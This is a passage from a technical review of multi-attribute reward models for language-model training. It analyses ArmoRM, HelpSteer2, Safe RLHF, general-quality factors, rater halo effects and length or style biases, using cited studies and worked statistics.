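Wang, Xiong and colleagues gave half weight to a fifth part, made of older test sets, and on that basis ArmoRM scores 89.0 and FsfairX 83.6. They credit the improvement to the heads and the gating network. But ArmoRM also learned from much more data, including 80,000 pairs built from step-by-step solutions, which may have helped with reasoning. A fairer comparison would keep FsfairX frozen and fit one new reward direction to the same million pairs. The paper doesn't report this comparison, so it's unclear how much the separate heads contributed.

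The results are also old, and ArmoRM is far behind the best models on RewardBench 2.

### What the name of a head means

Each of ArmoRM's 19 heads is a linear probe, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues call the fitting step linear probing. One network, trained to predict overall preference, computes a hidden state, and each head calculates its score as a different weighted sum of that state's components. The model has no separate mechanisms for checking honesty and safety, and the honesty head is named after the ratings used to fit it.

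The heads can distinguish responses only by what the frozen network's final hidden state records. Suppose FsfairX's final hidden state recorded accuracy and confidence only as a sum, because both made responses more likely to be preferred in its training data. A response with accuracy 1 and confidence 0 would then have the same hidden state as one with accuracy 0 and confidence 1, and all 19 heads would score the two equally. No set of honesty labels could fix that while the network stayed frozen. In practice, the final hidden state probably records more than the sum, since reward models inherit much information from their base models.

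A head can also learn to respond to something that merely correlates with its label. For example, the safety head may partly detect refusals, as several of the features that Shi and colleagues found seem to do. Testing each head on new responses with known ratings would be a first step toward checking this, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues report accuracy only for the combined score.

One advantage of freezing is that training the gating network on preferences can change how much weight the honesty head gets, but not what the head measures.

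### Regression on human ratings: HelpSteer2 and Nemotron

The Nemotron-4 reward model in the table comes from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024). It has five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* describes how they started from a base model with no preference training and trained the whole network to minimise the squared error on all five ratings together. All five outputs therefore rely on the same internal features, and only the ratings separate the attributes.

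At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4, and about half of all the annotations were discarded in quality control. The final dataset has 21,362 responses. Agreement between raters, measured by a weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. A learned score can hardly be clearer than the ratings it is trained to imitate, so the coherence score is probably much vaguer than the helpfulness score.

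Regression also fixes the scale, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves open: a model that predicts ratings is supposed to give 4 to an excellent answer on every prompt. For training policies, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined three of the outputs with weights that are the same for every prompt:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

These weights were chosen because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts, so the benchmark isn't an independent test of this combination.

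Neither of their models has a safety output, but the Nemotron version scores 91.5% on the safety part of RewardBench, and a version built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores 92.8%, slightly above ArmoRM. This surprised Wang, Dong and colleagues, who suggest that raters implicitly associate helpful responses with safe ones. A list of a model's outputs is therefore a poor guide to what it measures, because safety can affect the score through an output called "helpfulness", and other unnamed qualities presumably can too.

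### Separate networks for reward and cost: Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness more thoroughly, with two sets of labels and two networks. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often on the separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

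The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second network, the cost model, gives a higher score $C$ to more harmful responses. For a pair in which response $a$ is more harmful than response $b$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma(C_a - C_b) - \log \sigma(s_a C_a) - \log \sigma(s_b C_b),$$

where $s$ is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term puts the pair in the right order. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so zero becomes a boundary with a meaning, which an ordinary reward model's score lacks. On test data, cost models trained on all the labels ordered 70.4% of pairs correctly and put 85.8% of responses on the right side of zero.

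The policy is then trained to maximise reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. In effect it maximises $R - \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it's low enough. At any point in training, $\lambda$ is the same for all prompts, whereas ArmoRM's gating network adjusts the balance for each prompt. After three rounds, crowdworkers marked 2.45% of the policy's responses to the test prompts as harmful, down from 53.08%, so the cost model must have tracked much of what they meant by harm.

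Two networks that start from the same base model (here LLaMA-7B) can still share its blind spots. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example of a safe response that the Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.80, on the unsafe side, and argues that the model reacts to certain words regardless of context. The paper attributes this partly to the ranking term, which requires the model to rate one of two harmless responses as more harmful. That can't be the whole explanation, because costs of −1 and −3 would satisfy the ranking and still mark both responses as safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the two scores but applies the trade-off while a frozen policy is writing its response.

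### Predicting a range of ratings

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) keeps ArmoRM's frozen network and 19 attributes but predicts a distribution of ratings for each attribute instead of a single score. Each attribute has 19 linear outputs, one for every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th. If the 5th percentile for safety is 0.1 and the 95th is 0.9, similar responses received very different safety ratings. A gating network averages the attributes at each percentile. The attributes are as separate as they are in ArmoRM, since they still differ only in their labels and in the directions used to read them from the hidden state. The average score on RewardBench rose from 90.8 to 91.2, but safety accuracy fell from 92.2 to 91.1.

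Averaging percentiles tends to merge conflicting values, although Dorka hopes they will show up as separate peaks in the final distribution. If a response is certain to score 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and both count equally, every percentile of the combined distribution is 0.5, the same as for a response certain to score 0.5 on both. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) instead predicts a joint distribution over all the attributes, which could in principle preserve such a conflict. Like ArmoRM, it ignores attributes that have no label for a given response.

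### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities through which all the information for a prediction must pass. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose bottleneck has ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty and safety, with weights that depend on the prompt. The structure is close to ArmoRM's, but GPT-4o labelled the same response pairs for all ten concepts, so differences between the concepts can't come from differences between datasets. Laguna and colleagues also checked how well the model predicts each concept, a check they point out is missing from the work on ArmoRM.

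Laguna and colleagues train the model on concept labels and preference labels at the same time, so the preference loss can alter the concept scores. If politeness affects preferences but isn't among the ten concepts, training can push some information about politeness into the honesty score, which then no longer measures only honesty. Researchers who study concept bottlenecks call this leakage. The experiment was unlikely to reveal such leakage because the preference labels were calculated as a weighted sum of the ten concept labels, so nothing outside the ten could affect them. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that these concepts account for what people prefer.

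Laguna and colleagues report a problem that bears on ArmoRM. When they used hidden states from Llama 3 8B instead of the older LLaMA 2 7B, the concepts were already easy to read off, and extra concept labels barely helped. They suspect Llama 3 had seen UltraFeedback, the source of their response pairs, during pretraining. Llama 3 may also just be a better model that represents these qualities more clearly. In both cases, adding labels late in training mostly selects from what the network already encodes.

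### Designs from 2025 and 2026

The strongest general-purpose open reward models have mostly dropped separate scores. Nvidia's follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), found that the best regression model was trained on helpfulness alone. That model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.7 for a Bradley–Terry model that accounted for preference strength and 93.7 for a combination of the two methods. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents conventional reward models that output a single number, and an alternative that writes a critique before giving a score. Skywork-Reward-V2, the leader on RewardBench 2, also outputs a single number.

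More specialised models still produce separate scores, and some use more than a row of weights for each attribute. An early example, *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), trains a separate set of small adjustments to every layer of the network for each of several abilities, such as empathy in role play, so each ability can have its own features. But another network computes the final score from the internal states of these adjusted networks, called experts, rather than from their named scores, so the names don't constrain the final score.

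*IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a reward model for questions about research papers. It keeps a 20-billion-parameter language model frozen and scores each quality with a separate small transformer, which reads the hidden states of the last 50 tokens. These transformer heads can compute functions that a linear head cannot, but only from the information in those hidden states. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, trains the shared network together with its helpfulness and harmlessness heads, then freezes them and fits a small network to combine the two scores. Policies trained with this reward model improved only marginally, but those trained with a single-head reward model ended up far worse than they started.

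## Do the separate scores reduce to one general quality factor?

If helpful answers are usually also correct, honest and clear, a reward model's heads for these qualities will rank most answers alike. ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores may then mainly reflect a general quality factor, a single underlying dimension that accounts for most of the variation in all of them.

### Testing for a single factor

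Psychologists developed factor analysis to study intelligence tests, because people who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on others. Applied to attribute scores, the simplest version first rescales each score to have mean 0 and variance 1, then assumes that

$$r_i = \lambda_i\, g + u_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the score for attribute $i$, $g$ is the general factor, and the loading $\lambda_i$ is the attribute's correlation with that factor. The remainder $u_i$ belongs to one attribute alone and includes any noise. Under this model, two attributes correlate only because both depend on $g$, and their correlation is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$.

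Take helpfulness, correctness and honesty, and suppose each pair correlates at 0.8. The correlation matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue is $1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$, and the other two are 0.2 each. The total variance is 3, so the first component, which here is the average of the three scores, accounts for $2.6/3 = 87\%$ of it.

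A single number would still lose information from the separate scores. Among responses with the same helpfulness, honesty keeps $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of its original variance, or 29% if correctness is also fixed. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two attributes that correlate at 0.8 rank two random responses in opposite orders in $\arccos(0.8)/\pi \approx 20\%$ of cases. This is a large loss for reinforcement learning, which depends on such comparisons.

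Three attributes also can't properly test the model. Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so the model nearly always fits. With four attributes, it makes a prediction that can fail:

$$\rho_{12}\,\rho_{34} = \rho_{13}\,\rho_{24} = \rho_{14}\,\rho_{23},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between attributes $i$ and $j$. Suppose helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.8, complexity and verbosity also correlate at 0.8, and every other pair correlates at 0.3. The first product is 0.64 and the other two are 0.09, so there are at least two factors. The first component still carries 60% of the variance, which shows how little that percentage proves by itself.

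### Three places where attributes can merge

A general quality factor can come from the ratings themselves. If labellers who like a response rate it highly on every attribute, the labels vary along one dimension, and heads trained to predict them will learn that dimension even if the network represents the attributes separately.

Different qualities can also merge in the hidden states, as in the earlier example of a network that records only the sum of accuracy and confidence. Even perfect labels wouldn't help separate them in that case.

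The scores can also merge in the head weights. The final hidden state may represent honesty and helpfulness separately, but if the two rose and fell together in the training responses, the regression had little data to distinguish them and may have given both heads similar weights.

High correlations between the heads' scores are compatible with all three. The covariance of two heads' scores is

$$\text{cov}(r_i, r_j) = w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j,$$

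where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states over the responses that the researcher happened to use. With a hidden state of two numbers, the heads $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are at right angles, yet their scores correlate at 0.8 if the two numbers do. The heads $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. But on a set of responses that all share the same first number, their scores are perfectly opposed. So similar weights don't guarantee similar scores, and different weights don't guarantee different ones.

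### Correlations in human ratings

Wang, Dong and colleagues report how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and in the original HelpSteer data. The last column shows how closely raters agreed on each attribute (weighted kappa).

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
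| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A full factor analysis needs the correlations among all five attributes, but these four already rule out a single factor behind all of them. If there were one, helpfulness would need a loading of at least 0.94 to correlate with correctness at 0.94. Since helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only 0.06, verbosity's loading could then be at most $0.06/0.94 \approx 0.064$, and the factor would explain at most about 0.4% of its variance. The remaining variance can't all be noise, because raters agree on verbosity moderately well. It's still plausible that helpfulness and correctness share a general factor that also partly explains coherence.

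The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness is suspiciously high. If kappa is a fair measure of reliability, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.92. If raters made independent errors on each attribute, the correlation couldn't exceed that, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. (For single raters the limit would be 0.79.) Since the real correlation is higher, the same raters must be making related errors on both. One impression could be driving both marks, but a rater who judges each attribute honestly will also overrate both after missing a factual mistake.

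Wang, Dong and colleagues say the correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose from 0.85 to 0.94 because factual accuracy matters more once nearly all responses are coherent. Much of the rise may instead come from a wider spread of ratings, since the standard deviation of correctness rose from 0.99 to 1.27 on the five-point scale. If the part of correctness that helpfulness doesn't predict had stayed the same size, this wider spread would have raised the correlation to about 0.91. Using several raters per response instead of one probably accounts for some of the remaining rise, because averaging reduces noise.

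The correlation for coherence fell instead. Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4 and vary less than in HelpSteer, which leaves less room for them to correlate with anything else. Wang, Dong and colleagues give this explanation, and it seems right, since coherence probably didn't become less important to people.

Some other qualities correlate only weakly with overall quality. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that in Open Assistant, an earlier dataset, creativity correlated with quality at only 0.34 and humour at −0.10. When raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* explained their preferences, 49.4% of the explanations contained words linked to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to verbosity. These counts are weak evidence for separate qualities, partly because the word lists are crude ("complete" counts as correctness and "relevant" as coherence) and partly because people can form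 one overall impression and then give different reasons for it.

### The halo effect

Psychologists call it the halo effect when a rater's overall impression influences their marks for every separate quality. A teacher who likes an essay's argument may overrate its spelling. This effect would create a general factor in the ratings even if the qualities were unrelated.

Many attribute labels come from language models, so it matters whether those labels also show a halo effect. To build the *UltraFeedback* dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate responses on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave it a written description of each mark from 1 to 5 and required a reason for each rating. Truthfulness here means that the content fits the instructions and real-world knowledge, while honesty means expressing uncertainty where it is due, so a response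 could score high on one and low on the other.

One reward-model result in *UltraFeedback* bears indirectly on whether there is a general factor. A reward model trained on the average of the four ratings predicted human preferences correctly in 71.0% of cases across four datasets, compared with 69.9% for one trained on a single overall rating. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate ratings assess each response more precisely. But the average would also be more accurate if all four ratings were noisy measures of one general quality, because averaging reduces noise. The comparison is also confounded, as Cui and colleagues point out, because GPT-4 saw four responses side by side when giving the separate ratings but only one at a time when giving the overall rating.

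The most careful test of halo in model judges is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a single-author preprint whose hypotheses were registered in advance. Twelve language models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, giving separate marks for five competencies. Better essays tend to do better on all five, so the raw marks would correlate even without halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay, the judge's severity and the competency, and examined only the prediction errors. These errors correlate if a judge that marks an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to mark it higher than predicted on argument and structure.

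The correlation averaged 0.26 over the judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters on two sets of English essays averaged 0.15, so the judges seemed to show more halo. However, this compared different essays, languages and marking schemes. Sunkavalli then had the judges mark the same English essays as the human raters, on the same traits, and the result reversed:

| English essay set | Judges: range | Judges: median | Two human raters |
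|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Even the values for the same human raters changed with the statistical model, from between 0.00 and 0.26 when it covered only human marks to between 0.36 and 0.59 when it covered judges and humans together. Any single number for how much halo a dataset contains therefore depends heavily on the method, and Sunkavalli rightly regards the question as unresolved.

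Asking for each competency score in a separate call lowered the halo measure in five of six cheaper judges and roughly halved the median, from 0.31 to 0.16. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also prefer judging one criterion at a time, citing work on halo in human ratings that goes back to 1920. But in their tests, judging whole rubrics at once didn't change the main conclusions about accuracy, so reducing halo doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate.

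Differences in severity between raters can produce a similar pattern without any halo. If half of the raters give one point more on everything, pooling all the marks adds 0.25 to the variance of each attribute and to the covariance between them. Two attributes whose marks are otherwise unrelated, each with a variance of 1, would then have a correlation of $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. Sunkavalli's judges differed in severity by as much as 219 points on ENEM's 1,000-point scale. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, so differences in severity probably affect its correlations too, although averaging over three raters dilutes the effect.

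### Four directions inside two reward models

Nadaf looked for merged qualities inside Skywork and ArmoRM. For each of four qualities, the software calculates a direction from pairs of answers in which one is better on that quality, as with the concept directions. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. The software classified no pair of qualities as "orthogonal" or "in conflict" in either model.

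Much of this similarity follows from how the directions are made. All four are averages of better answers minus worse ones, so they share whatever distinguishes a chosen answer from a rejected one in general. Write each direction as

$$d_i = a\,c + b\,s_i,$$

where $c$ is the shared part and $s_i$ is specific to the quality. Let them all be unit vectors at right angles to one another, with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The cosine between any two directions is then $a^2$. If the shared part makes up half of each direction's squared length, every cosine is 0.5, even though the specific parts have nothing in common.

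Removing the reward direction from each vector and recalculating the cosines probably isn't a sufficient correction. The six concept directions that Nadaf measured in Skywork have cosines of at most 0.34 with the reward direction. If the four quality directions are similar, the reward direction accounts for no more than about $0.34^2 \approx 0.12$ of each cosine. The rest of the shared part must be something else, perhaps the length or fluency of chosen answers. A better control would be to remove a "chosen minus rejected" direction built from unrelated pairs, such as maths solutions.

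ArmoRM's figures are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether they compare directions of this kind or the heads' weight vectors. If the figures come from hidden states, the 19 heads can't explain any difference from Skywork, because ArmoRM's hidden states come from the frozen FsfairX.

Nadaf also compared the ten components with the largest attributions to the score for each quality, such as helpfulness or safety. The overlap between two qualities is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork and from 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. Nadaf concludes that Skywork uses the same components for every quality, while ArmoRM uses different ones.

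That overstates the contrast. With lists of ten, an overlap of 0.82 means nine shared components, 0.67 means eight and 0.43 means six. So the lists share nine or ten components in Skywork and six to eight in ArmoRM, while two random lists drawn from 64 sublayers would share one or two. ArmoRM's lists may also differ because its score gaps are tiny, which makes the rankings noisier. Comparing lists made from two halves of the helpfulness pairs would show how much overlap to expect from a single quality.

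Two scores can rely on the same model components without reflecting the same judgement. For example, one MLP can respond both to a false date in a history answer and to a dangerous instruction in a chemistry answer. The lists of components are also based on attribution, which doesn't measure causal effects.

### A theorem about preference and attribute scores

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, try to connect the overall score to the attribute scores mathematically. Their reward model has one head for overall preference, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and another that predicts HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. Both read the same hidden state, and the whole network learns from both losses together. The theorem says that after training,

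$$\text{average attribute score} \geq c \times \text{preference score} - \varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. It assumes that the two scores are positively related, which is much of what a believer in a general factor would want to prove.

The inequality is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the hidden states have a limited length, so two linear scores calculated from them can only differ by a limited amount, and for any $c$, some $\varepsilon$ makes the inequality true. A high average can also hide a failure. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0 average 3.2, the same as five ratings of 3.2.

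In the experiments, policies trained on the preference head alone did about as well as policies trained on the average of both heads, as one would expect if the attributes added little to overall preference. But the attribute ratings had already shaped the hidden state that the preference head uses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also scored the policies with another reward model that gives a single preference score, so an improvement in one attribute would count only if it raised that score.

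### How the choice of responses changes the correlations

The same two attributes, scored by the same raters, can be strongly correlated in one set of responses and weakly correlated in another. Suppose both attributes depend on the capability of the model that wrote the response, which contributes a variance of $V$ to each, and each also has an independent part with variance 1. The correlation between them is then $V/(V+1)$. In a set of responses from very weak and very strong models, $V$ might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. In a set from a single model, $V$ might be 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.2.

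UltraFeedback is closer to the first case. Cui and colleagues collected responses from 17 models, ranging from Pythia-12B and Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and stronger models tend to be better at everything. (They also gave the models different principles to follow, such as being truthful, which should make the attributes somewhat less correlated.) Reinforcement learning is closer to the second case, because all the responses come from one policy. It also compares responses to the same prompt, which removes the differences between easy and hard prompts that raise or lower all the scores together. A general factor found in a mixed dataset may therefore be much weaker during reinforcement learning.

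HelpSteer2 has two responses for each prompt, so researchers could correlate the differences in ratings between the two responses instead of the ratings themselves. This would remove the effect of the prompt, but the two responses always come from different sources, which may still differ in overall ability.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how strongly the measured agreement between items can depend on how much the answers vary. Zhu built 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might or might not contain, so Zhu knew the correct verdicts in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers. Zhu used KR-20, a standard coefficient that is near 1 when items agree closely, to measure how consistently the ten items ranked the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In a simulation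 with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

The example also shows that a consistent total doesn't require closely related parts. The average correlation between two checklist items was only 0.098. For ten items, the standard formula turns that into

$$\frac{10 \times 0.098}{1 + 9 \times 0.098} \approx 0.52.$$

A reward model's attribute scores could form a fairly stable average in the same way while telling a reader quite different things.

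Feuer and colleagues (2025) calculated a related coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, for each factor of a judging rubric and compared it across four model judges. All four judged the same benchmark, so the choice of responses can't explain the differences in alpha. Zhu, who discusses this work, points out that a high alpha doesn't establish accuracy, since alpha can rise when a judge repeats its errors within a response.

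### Qualities that conflict

Dangerous requests are the clearest case against reducing the scores to one factor, because Safe RLHF can rank the same responses in opposite orders for helpfulness and harmlessness. A single score can still be highest for the refusal, but it can't represent both rankings.

Averages over many prompts can hide this conflict. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at +0.6 on ordinary prompts and −0.8 on dangerous ones, and one prompt in ten is dangerous. If both groups have the same averages and spreads, the overall correlation is $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.46$, which looks like mild support for a common factor. UltraFeedback, which was used to train five of ArmoRM's heads, is poorly suited to revealing the conflict because Cui and colleagues deliberately left out safety conversations.

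Fit with a particular user can also vary separately from the other qualities. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) took a reward model that predicts the five HelpSteer2 attributes and tested it on pairs of responses in which one suited a given user better. None of the five scores correlated much with which response that was. On the easy pairs, the personalised response usually got the higher verbosity score, but often because the alternative was generic. A small correlation is to be expected if the rejected responses were otherwise good, as they may have been on the harder pairs. Even so, the five scores aren't enough to judge which response suits the user better.

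Researchers could check how much such differences affect ArmoRM's score by giving each prompt the gating weights of another prompt and counting how many preference pairs change order. If all the heads ranked responses identically and on the same scale, no pairs would change order, because any positive weights that sum to 1 would give the same ranking. Many changes would therefore rule out a single factor for those pairs, but few changes would be less informative, since the gating network might use similar weights for most prompts.

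### Test pairs that differ in one attribute

Another easy test is to compare ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads, one trained on people's ratings in HelpSteer and the other on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. If the heads measure helpfulness, they should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a different attribute from its own dataset. If HelpSteer helpfulness instead correlates most strongly with HelpSteer correctness, the heads may reflect who gave the ratings as much as the attribute being rated.

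To settle whether two heads measure separate things, researchers need responses in which the attributes vary independently. They could start with a question whose answer nobody knows, such as how many people attended a village fair in 1911, and write four replies:

| | Admits that the number is unknown | Invents a number |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests where to look for records | A | B |
| Adds nothing else | C | D |

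An honesty head should score A and C, which admit ignorance, about equally and well above B and D. Suppose it gives A 0.9, B 0.5, C 0.6 and D 0.2. Admitting ignorance then raises the score by an average of $(0.9 + 0.6 - 0.5 - 0.2)/2 = 0.4$ points, but giving useful advice, as A and B do, also raises it by $(0.9 + 0.5 - 0.6 - 0.2)/2 = 0.3$ points. Repeating this over hundreds of questions would show how strongly the head tracks each quality.

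The replies have to be written carefully because some attributes depend on each other by definition. For example, an invented number also makes a reply less helpful to someone who relies on it, so a helpfulness head's score may reasonably vary across both rows and columns. Correctness is even harder to separate from helpfulness, which may partly explain why the two correlate so strongly in HelpSteer2.

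*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model judges, using edits that should change a verdict and edits that should not. It also reports that scoring rules that ignore the quality being judged still reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so agreement with ordinary labels is poor evidence that a head measures what its name suggests. Nobody appears to have published the crossed test for the heads of an open reward model.

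The same four replies could also show where two attributes merge. If the honesty head gives higher scores to replies with useful advice, researchers can ask people to rate the replies for honesty under the original instructions. If those ratings are also higher for replies with advice, the labels are at least part of the cause. Researchers can then train a new linear probe for honesty on the frozen hidden states, using only balanced sets like this one, and test it on new questions. If the probe's scores don't depend on the advice, the hidden states separate the two qualities and the head's weights combine them. If every probe's scores still depend on the advice, even with plenty of training data, the final hidden state probably doesn't separate the qualities in a form that any linear head could use.

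## How much of the score rests on length, style and other shortcuts?

Imagine a reward model that can detect only which of two answers is longer, and a dataset in which the longer answer wins 60% of the time. If the model gives the longer answer a bonus of $\beta$ points, its average loss is

$$-0.6 \log \sigma(\beta) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-\beta).$$

The loss is 0.693 without a length bonus and falls to its minimum of 0.673 when $\sigma(\beta) = 0.6$, which corresponds to a bonus $\beta$ of about 0.41 points. Training will produce this bonus whether the labellers liked long answers or liked correct answers that happened to be longer.

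A bonus for length improves a network's predictions less if the network can also recognise correct answers. If the labellers always chose the correct answer and the network always recognised it, length wouldn't improve the predictions at all. If the network recognises the correct answer in only half of the pairs, using length still lowers the loss on the other half. So shortcuts should matter most where the quality people wanted is hard for the network to detect.

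### Length in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this on reward models built from LLaMA-7B, using three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. Stack takes its preferences from upvotes on a technical question site. RLCD contains pairs of chat replies from a language model that was prompted to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other.

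| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing lengths | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing lengths | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Always choosing the longer answer achieves roughly half of each reward model's improvement over guessing. Singhal and colleagues calculated the correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt, and their results suggest an even heavier reliance on length. The WebGPT data has the weakest preference for longer answers, but the reward model trained on it has the strongest correlation.

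This is possible because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the bonus. Suppose a score is 0.2 times length plus 0.2 times everything else, with both parts independent and each with a variance of 1. Length then has a small weight but correlates with the score at 0.71, because the model has learned little else. The WebGPT model, with an accuracy of 61.5%, may be such a case. Singhal and colleagues also found that the models were nearly undecided on most training pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

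To balance the data, they discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, either because length had helped predict the labels or because less data remained. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score hardly changed. The model may have learned to reward something more common in long answers, such as detail.

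A correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length is weak evidence that the model rewards length itself. A model that scored answers only on completeness would also give long answers higher scores, since a complete answer usually takes more words.

### Pairs that differ in one property

A better test changes the suspect property and leaves the rest of the response alone, producing what researchers call a counterfactual pair. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an open reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A correct one, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description false but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score by 0.19, to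 4.66.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran such comparisons for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote a response to increase the property, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of GPT-4o's rewriting should be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice served as the standard. The four reward models had different base models but were trained on the same preference data, version 0.2 of the data behind the first Skywork models.

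Across all five properties, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs and chose the altered version much more often than people did. On average, the five properties correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the properties as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, which understates the problem because the correlations have opposite signs.

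The disagreement rate measures bias poorly when people are divided. If people prefer the altered version in half of the pairs, a model whose choices are unrelated to theirs will disagree with them half of the time, whether it always prefers that version or never does. People were divided in this way over sycophancy. The reward models disagreed with them on 40.6% of those pairs, but chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Language models acting as judges chose it in about 75% to 85% of cases, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

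It is also hard to change one property of an answer without changing others. In one of the paper's examples, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol, and uses more technical vocabulary. Someone who prefers the long version may want the extra information rather than the length.

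Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the preferences to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, it was the preferred response 54.4% of the time. They then retrained the reward models with added pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted property. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement over sycophancy rose to 44.4%, because the models already chose sycophantic responses less often than people did, and retraining made them choose those responses even less often.

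That overcorrection follows from how they built the pairs. A property that appears only in losing responses receives a penalty, by the same mechanism that gives length a bonus. To keep jargon from affecting the score, they would need to add pairs in which it appears as often in the winning response as in the losing one.

### Style against substance in RM-Bench

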